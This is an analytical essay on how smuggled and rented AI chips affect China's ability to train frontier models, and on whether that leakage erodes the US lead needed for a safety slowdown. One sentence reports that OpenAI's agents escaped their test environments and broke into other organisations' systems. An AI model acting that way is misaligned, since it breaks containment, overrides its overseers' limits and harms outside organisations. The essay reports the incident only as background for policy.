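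### How firm the 10^26 figure is

Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models but did not say which ones stayed under it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that many of them used "considerably less". The thread also relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure covers all of training, including both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

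The largest Claude models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, assumes 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, an early version of Anthropic's strongest public model, and guesses that a bigger model due to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but they are useful as harder targets. The median smuggled stock could do nearly seven runs of the first size at once, or just over one of the second.

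Even a developer that matched every public model would still be some way behind Anthropic's internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2.

### From a stock of chips to a working cluster

Most buyers of smuggled chips could not attempt a run of this size. Traders described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and 300 H100s would need about 27 years to perform 10^26 operations. The largest order they mentioned, 2,000 chips, would need four years. Some buyers are not AI developers. One order in Epoch AI's database, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

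The biggest smuggling cases could supply a much larger cluster. The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers that prosecutors say went to China amounts to about 29,000 H100e, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three months. But brokers handled those servers, and it is unclear how many buyers shared them. The best evidence of a large cluster is a US official's allegation in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably "clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government got this information.

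Scattered ownership of chips is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a developer can train on chips that others own. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips belonging to two Chinese firms because neither firm had enough on its own. Moonshot also had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers to one another and across data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, which relays a report in The Information.

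Joining servers in this way slows training. Inside an H100 server, each chip can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second, but the usual network between servers gives each chip only about 50. The chips therefore spend more time waiting for data, and utilisation falls. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining on H800s, whose links are slower than the H100's. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 52,000 H100s instead of 32,500, and at 15% it takes 87,000.

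Reinforcement learning is even less efficient, because the model spends most of that stage generating answers. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation during this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. However, separate servers can generate answers without constantly exchanging data, so poor networking does less harm to reinforcement learning than to pretraining.

Serving users takes up more of the chips. Nobody has published what share of smuggled chips is used for serving, but Chinese developers have reasons to keep their best chips for training. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot serves Kimi K3 on H20s and recommends at least 64 of them for one installation. Those 64 chips have the arithmetic speed of only about 10 H100e, which would be nearly useless for a frontier run. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 ban, by Epoch AI's count,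 so it has a large legal stock of chips for serving. Even so, Moonshot ran out of capacity soon after K3's release and put new subscribers on a waiting list. A company that is short of capacity will be tempted to move some of its training chips to serving.

Breakdowns matter less. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, but kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. Owners of smuggled chips can't send them back to Nvidia, so failed chips will accumulate. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, a cluster would lose 2% or 3% of its chips during a 90-day run, and perhaps a fifth over two years.

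The table below combines these corrections. Only the utilisation figures come from a published range, and the other percentages are rough judgements.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in large clusters | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Of those, free for training | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Of those, in working order | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Utilisation | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Runs at once, low estimate | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
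| Runs at once, median estimate | 6 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Runs at once, high estimate | 14 | 3 | 0.3 |

A result below one means that the run would take longer than 90 days. On the middle assumptions, the median stock could complete about one run in 90 days, down from 20, and the stock in the low estimate could still complete one in a little over five months. The strict assumptions reverse the answer, because the median stock would need 22 months and the model would be well out of date by then. But they require all four corrections to be severe at once, which seems unlikely given how much developers are willing to pay for large clusters.

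On the middle assumptions, the median stock would take about seven months to complete a larger run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and nearly three years to complete one of 1.5 × 10^27. It would probably have been enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026, but it is poorly suited to training their successors on time.

Estimates of usable computing power need smaller corrections for rented chips, because these usually come with support and a proper network. A third of the chips in the Oracle lease, at a single site, would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, although a site of that size now falls under the November 2026 licensing rule.

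### The experiments around a final run

Before the final training run, a developer uses a great deal of compute to test ideas on small models, generate training data, and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, while the Chinese companies each spent between $140 million and $220 million over a comparable period.

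This correction lowers the estimate the most. If a developer has a cluster just large enough to finish a frontier run in 90 days and divides its time as MiniMax did, the final run and related work will occupy the cluster for about 13 months. At OpenAI's ratio, they will take two and a half years. Before any other correction, the median smuggled stock would then support between two and five developers working at this pace, compared with the 20 runs given by simple division.

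Two things make the need for experimental compute easier to meet. Many experiments fit on a few hundred chips, so clusters too small for the final run are still useful for research if the same developer has them. A follower can also skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu explain that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that just learning that something is possible lets a competitor focus its efforts. If followers do save compute this way, final runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and it is hard to conclude much from three companies and wide margins of error.

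Developers object to judging a model by its final run. When rumours put the cost of training Moonshot's K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin replied that the figure was not official and that the true cost "includes exploration, failed experiments, and endless iteration", according to zhangxinyue (2025). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $105 million to $210 million, or about 1% to 2% of that bill. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computing a leading company uses beyond a single training run.

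How much a shortage of research compute slows a developer depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a developer with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would make progress at about 35% of the leader's rate. The exponents are uncertain, but leaked compute could plausibly let a company reproduce a frontier model without letting it develop the next one as fast as its rivals.

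### INF Tech's 2,300 chips

Tan argues that the Blackwell chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer than it would need to train new ones". The chips have about as much computing power as 5,300 H100s, and at 40% utilisation they could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

That falls short of 10^26 by a factor of about six. INF Tech could reach 10^26 in 18 months, or in nine if it used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and got the full speedup. Many Claude models took considerably less than 10^26, so the gap to some of them must be smaller. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about three weeks.

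Tan's claim looks stronger for the most demanding models, where the shortfall is about 18 times for a run of 3 × 10^26 and 90 times for one of 1.5 × 10^27. It also looks stronger if the start-up had to run its own experiments, which would widen the gap for a 10^26 model to between 27 and 64 times. So "orders of magnitude" is roughly right for a company trying to lead the field, but wrong for one that already has a working training recipe. Tan wrote in May 2026, seven months before Anthropic's disclosure, when most outside estimates of the compute used in frontier runs were higher.

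INF Tech used its chips for financial and scientific applications, and nothing suggests that it was trying to build a frontier model. But the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 55 days. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply to models trained with at least that much compute, according to IT之家.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time, and it matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on several measures, according to The Next Web. But Moonshot admitted in its announcement that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and those two models, as Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports. K3 is still the strongest case for thinking that leaked chips have already helped train a model near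 the frontier.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations on social media, the first about chips. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes him as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" shows that Kratsios was inferring what the Thai chips were used for, and he did not name K3 in that sentence.

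The second accusation was that Moonshot had copied American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Kratsios described a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to Quartz (2026), and claimed that Moonshot had used it on Fable. The Next Web notes that Kratsios gave no evidence for the claim about Fable.

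Moonshot does not seem to have publicly answered either accusation. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's AI progress came from self-reliance and openness, and that China opposed politicizing technology and trade, according to Wallstreetcn. Another Chinese response, in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, urged Americans to "discard prejudice" and stop smearing China's achievements. Neither reply addresses where Moonshot trained the model. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that BIS has since opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips.

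Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources said these were H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s, but it did not deny the arrangement or say which chips it had provided. A person familiar with Moonshot also told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, without saying whether it rented or bought them. These accounts are compatible with The Information's report about Blackwells at two Chinese firms, since a developer can use different clusters for different stages of training. But they all come from anonymous sources, and none shows how much of K3's training ran on each cluster.

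Some of this compute may not be leakage. If the Alibaba chips were H200s imported under the January 2026 policy, they were legal. If Alibaba was subletting chips that a foreign firm owned abroad, as Chinese cloud companies sometimes do, they count as remote access. GB300s in Thailand would be leakage even though renting them was mostly legal at the time. Only the GB300 servers that Moonshot allegedly acquired would clearly breach the export rules.

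No one has published K3's training compute, but the reported cluster allows a rough estimate. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 20,000 H200s would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or about 4 × 10^25 at 25%. Allowing for shorter or longer runs widens the range to roughly 2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. The parameter count does not narrow this range much, because models of this size usually use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word. Blackwells would add an unknown amount to the total.

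The estimate agrees well with Anthropic's disclosure. Both suggest that in 2026 a developer could reach or nearly reach the frontier with fewer than about 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand H200s equal 3% of the median estimate of smuggled compute, or a fifth of the chips in Tencent's lease. Bloomberg called those 20,000 chips a substantial part of everything Moonshot had.

Some Chinese developers train large models without leaked chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips. Parameter count is a weak guide to quality, though, and a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a frontier model on domestic chips is difficult or impossible. But Chinese chipmakers are building larger systems. Wallstreetcn reports that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer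 maker, opened a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in July 2026. If clusters like that work well, Chinese developers will still benefit from leaked chips but depend on them less.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their performance offers another check on the absolute test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete, and cites an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

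These lags depend on which tests are used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing every generation of models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Developers can also train for well-known tests, and none of these measures includes American companies' unreleased models. The true lag is probably longer than three months, but it would have to be far longer to support the argument that Chinese developers lack the compute to train a model of roughly frontier quality.

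It is harder to say how much of this is due to leaked chips. Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can pay for, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's calculation, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Access to chips isn't the only thing that determines a developer's position. Chinese developers also have domestic chips and legal imports, and they can save compute through distillation and better algorithms.

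Distillation seems to be common. Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu, and it has accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of running an even larger campaign through 25,000 fake accounts. The method works because a strong model's answers contain the results of expensive training. A developer collects the stronger model's good solutions to many problems and trains its own model to produce similar ones, instead of paying for the long trial and error that first produced them.

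Distillation cannot replace most of a training run, however. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 26 billion tokens. Pretraining a large model takes more than ten trillion, so the copied text would be about a quarter of 1% of that, or under 3% if the exchanges were ten times as long. The savings must come mainly in the later stages of training and the experiments around them.

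The stages after pretraining can make a large difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically at the end of pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A follower that copies what a leader learned after pretraining could therefore improve its model substantially without more chips. It would still need enough compute to pretrain a strong base model, and someone else would have to train a better model first.

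Better algorithms and data can save compute without copying. A forum post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that the Gopher models of 2021 matched two later model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation. One benchmark is weak evidence, and because the most efficient family was also the oldest, the comparison is better evidence for the value of a good training recipe than for steady progress. The post acknowledges that newer Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 owe part of their larger savings to distillation or paid data labelling. Nobody has separated these causes for K3, so we cannot infer from its short lag how much compute was used to train it.

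### A fixed stock of chips and a moving frontier

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute one year later. According to Epoch AI, whose capabilities index builds on that work, the method places models on a common scale using their benchmark results, then uses data on their training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software.

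At that rate, a leak that stays the same size becomes more useful every year. But frontier runs also grow, by a factor of 4.2 a year on McGuire's figure. The table projects both trends from a 10^26 run at the end of 2026, with the smuggled stock fixed at 660,000 H100e and utilisation at 40%.

| End of year | H100s needed for 90 days to match a 2026 model | Size of a frontier run | Frontier runs the fixed stock could do at once |
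|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32,500 | 1 × 10^26 | 20 |
| 2027 | 5,400 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 2028 | 900 | 2 × 10^27 | 1 |
| 2029 | 150 | 7 × 10^27 | 0.3 |

By the end of 2027, a cluster the size of INF Tech's could train a model as capable as a 2026 frontier model in about three months. By the end of 2028, the 758 H100s that BIS lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence could train one in under four months. Chip controls can therefore delay a particular capability, but if these trends continue, training a model with that capability will soon take too few chips for the controls to block.

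The stock of smuggled compute is growing, but not fast enough to keep up with the frontier. If smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, the stock will grow by less than half during 2027, while frontier runs quadruple in size. A fixed stock that could do 20 frontier runs at the end of 2026 could do only one at the end of 2028. With the corrections for scattered, busy and badly connected chips, it would fail the absolute test by the end of 2027. Better algorithms benefit everyone, so they do not help a follower catch up unless it adopts them as quickly as the leader.

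Neither trend is certain to continue. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's modest training compute to rapid algorithmic progress, which suggests that the largest runs need not quadruple every year for models to improve. If the largest runs grow more slowly, leaked chips will remain sufficient for longer. Followers may also get new methods late, because leading companies publish less than they used to. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of about three. If so, a developer who knew them could train a model like Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26.

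Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after pretraining. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. McCandlish expects progress to quicken further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much bigger. That would favour developers with plenty of compute for experiments, the resource a company relying on leaked chips is most likely to lack.

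## Whether leakage defeats restraint between rivals

A few per cent of the smuggled chips may be enough to train a model near the frontier, but that alone doesn't make a slowdown impossible. Whether leakage defeats a slowdown depends on how much sooner it could let a rival catch up, given everything else the rival has.

### Why a lead makes restraint possible

A race raises the risk of catastrophe because caution takes time. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a new model can delay, retrain or abandon it, but each option gives a rival time to catch up. If the developer fears being overtaken, it may go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back. The rival faces the same choice, so both may take risks that neither would take alone.

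The size of the lead limits how long the leader can wait. Suppose that fixing a flaw takes four months. A leader that is nine months ahead can fix it and still be five months ahead. If it is only three months ahead, its rival reaches the same capability before the fix is finished, perhaps with the same flaw. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the US lead over China to "buy more time to manage risks".

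Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for pacing the frontier after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

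Governments will decide whether to slow down based on the lead they think they have, and published views of that lead differ widely. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes researchers at Stanford who found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* calls a gap of only months a dead heat. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, Dan Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead. A president who believed the Stanford finding would see no room for a pause, while one who believed Wang might allow a pause of several months. Either view could be wrong, and a government that overestimates its lead may slow down and be overtaken.

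### China's compute by source

In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up China's chips by source and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and got nearly the same result. The last column below is a rough update to the end of 2026.

| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate, H100e | 90% range | End of 2026 |
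|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 540,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 1.78 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 1.14 million |
| Rented chips | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 600,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 4.1 million |

The update adds Huawei's 2026 output and about 80,000 licensed H200s. It replaces ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median and assumes smuggling continued at its 2025 rate. Its rental figure is the 600,000 assumed in the forecast for 2027. It leaves out what other Chinese chip designers made in 2026, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

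A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes rentals.

Nearly half of China's legal imports are H20s, which add little to training. Nvidia's legal sales to China of chips that suit large training runs (the A100, A800 and H800) total only about 217,000 H100e. China has smuggled in at least twice that amount, according to the median estimates of both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI.

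### H200 sales

The January 2026 licensing policy could have greatly changed these totals, but few of the chips had arrived by the summer. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

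Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

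AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because that many chips would cost at least $15 billion at the same prices. If the number is right, Beijing could approve those chips and add almost as much compute as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

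Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei's most limiting shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the year's output uses slower memory instead, which suits the first stage of answering a prompt but little else.

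With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smugglers can bring in HBM as well as finished chips, but even if they supplied ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts Huawei at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, which is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. If the estimate is right, smuggled chips make up a larger share of China's compute than the table suggests.

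China's domestic chips may also be less useful in practice than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

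### The American lead in compute

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 study from the Institute for Progress, estimates the American advantage in computing power at roughly 10-to-1 between the five largest developers on each side and 8-to-1 between the two countries. If both ratios count chips the same way, the leading American developers hold a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese developers do. The ratio between developers matters more in a race to build the next model, and the national ratio more for running AI throughout an economy.

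Other estimates of the national ratio are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the world's capacity and China 12%, or about 6-to-1. Wang puts the ratio at about 7-to-1 and Parrack at 9-to-1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the shares at 75% and 15% for 2024, or 5-to-1, and projected that they would hold through 2027 even if smuggling continued.

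Some of this spread comes from how rented chips are counted. If 72% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are in the United States, it has 14.4 million, or 8 times the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China. Adding the million or so that China rents to its total lowers the ratio to 5-to-1. Counting by ownership has another problem, because it would credit Oracle with chips that Tencent uses.

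Renting could in principle give Chinese companies far more compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) starts from the 20 million H100e and subtracts chips in China, chips held by companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for American frontier developers. That leaves about 9 million, King's upper limit on Chinese rentals. If Chinese companies rented all of them, they would have more than half the world's AI compute. King thinks the true number is probably near the 670,000 in press reports.

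### What the smuggled share is worth in time

A compute ratio becomes a lead time when one asks how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now:

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows threefold a year, an 8-to-1 advantage is a lead of about 23 months. Epoch AI's median estimate has smuggling supplying roughly a third of China's compute. Without those chips China would have two-thirds as much, and the ratio would rise from 8-to-1 to 12-to-1, or a lead of about 27 months. The smuggled chips therefore cost the United States between four and five months:

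12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.4 months

The inputs describe different things. The one-third share comes from an April 2026 estimate of chips inside China at the end of 2025, while the 8-to-1 ratio comes from December 2026. The growth rate is a compromise between two of Epoch AI's findings. In January, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. By October, Epoch AI put the doubling time for new capacity at nine months, or growth of about 2.5 times a year.

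Fortunately the starting ratio cancels out, so the time depends only on the share that leaked and the growth rate. The table varies both.

| Compute removed | Share of China's stock | New ratio, from 8-to-1 | Months at 2.5× growth | Months at 3× | Months at 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled (ChinaTalk, counting rentals in the stock) | 16% | 9.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI, low) | 20% | 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
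| Smuggled (ChinaTalk, without rentals) | 25% | 11 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Smuggled (worked example) | 33% | 12 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Smuggled and rented (ChinaTalk) | 52% | 17 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI, high) | 59% | 19 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 8.9 |

Smuggled chips are 28% of China's compute with rentals and 33% without them in the rough update to the end of 2026, so the worked example is still reasonable. The result depends much less on the growth rate than on which chips are counted in China's stock, particularly if Chinese-made chips and H20s are of little use for training. If those are left out, the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate make up about two-thirds of the training compute inside China, and removing them would set China back about a year. Leaving them out entirely is too extreme, because Chinese developers have trained some large models on domestic chips, but someone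 who doubts Huawei's chips should worry more about smuggling.

Uncertainty about the leak also affects how large a lead a government can rely on. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling gives a lead of 8-to-1, then, with everything else fixed, the bottom of its range gives 10-to-1 and the top gives 5-to-1, a difference of about seven months. A cautious government would plan for 5-to-1. Better evidence about smuggling could therefore make restraint easier, even if no shipments were stopped, as long as the true figure is near the median or below.

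In practice, policy can only reduce future smuggling. If smuggling stopped completely at the end of 2026, China would gain about 480,000 fewer H100e during 2027, or roughly 9% of the total it would otherwise have at year-end. At threefold annual growth, that shortfall amounts to a one-month delay.

### Why compute may overstate the lead

A compute lead of 23 months is much longer than any measured gap between American and Chinese models. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, and Wang estimates a gap of six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

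If a 23-month lead in compute produces a three-to-nine-month lead in capability, each month of compute lead is worth four to twelve days of capability. The 4.4 months from smuggling would then shrink to about two and a half to seven weeks. This estimate assumes that every month of compute counts equally, which nobody has tested, but it is probably closer to the truth than counting the 4.4 months in full.

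The gap in capability is smaller than the gap in chips because ideas spread more easily. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs, although analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. Chinese developers have also become more efficient. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that China's AI industry as a whole prioritizes efficient models and wide adoption over a race to human-level AI, so comparing chips may also be a poor guide to what the two sides are trying to do.

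Chips still matter even as developers become more efficient. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China graduates more science and engineering PhDs than the United States and can generate several times as much electricity, and that DeepSeek has matched American developers' efficiency. If China matches or leads the United States in everything else, chips are the main reason it is behind.

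### If AI does the research

Capability could depend much more on compute if AI systems take over AI research, because a developer would then need chips to run its AI researchers as well as their experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research doesn't divide neatly into tasks that many workers can do at once.

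Those two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A Chinese developer that lost a third of its compute would then work about 19% more slowly and lose more than two months of progress over a year. A leader working 1.9 times as fast as a follower would do nearly 23 months of the follower's research every year, so a gap of a few months could widen quickly if the leader's discoveries stayed secret.

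In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so a compute advantage speeds up progress more when AI does the research. With equally good human researchers, eight times the compute makes software progress about 2.5 times as fast. If AI does all the research, labour also grows with compute, so the exponents add up to one and progress is eight times as fast. Parrack's estimate is closer to the first case because it allows for the difficulty of doing research in parallel.

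Researchers disagree about how much compute will limit automated research. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can run the experiments that lead to more efficient models, which helps it pull further ahead. RAND similarly argues that the compute American companies have left over from training frontier models lets them try more approaches. Tadepalli's 2026 analysis attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its growing research compute. On this view, research is limited more by the compute needed to test ideas than by the supply of ideas, so a thousand AI researchers who share a small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results.

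The other side holds that better researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models, and finding errors by reading code. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast with no additional compute for experiments. This view fits Sam McCandlish's expectation that AI-led research will speed up progress. It also has some support from 2025 and 2026, when Chinese developers narrowed the gap with far fewer chips.

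That record comes from a period when people led most of the research and followers could study or copy the leader's models. It is weaker evidence about a leader that uses its best systems internally and publishes little. The question is still open because nobody has published an experiment comparing automated research at two very different levels of compute.

Leaked chips and the American lead in chips both matter more if compute limits automated research. In that case, the leaks help a rival substantially, but the American lead is also large and likely to grow. If compute doesn't limit it, a rival with good enough models could catch up with the chips it already has.

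### Whether the leak already makes restraint unsafe

Some people think it is too late for one country to slow down alone. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China needs only a "critical mass" of chips, just as a country can deter a nuclear attack with fewer warheads than its rival. It estimates that China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough to keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. If that many chips are enough to build a dangerous system, an 8-to-1 advantage doesn't protect a country that stops.

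The argument is strongest against a complete halt. The A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally could supply a run on 100,000 H100e, at least if their owners pooled them, so China could reach the smaller critical mass without leaked computing power. It probably needs the leak to reach the larger one. But CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would put the critical mass out of reach again for a country that doesn't obtain many more chips.

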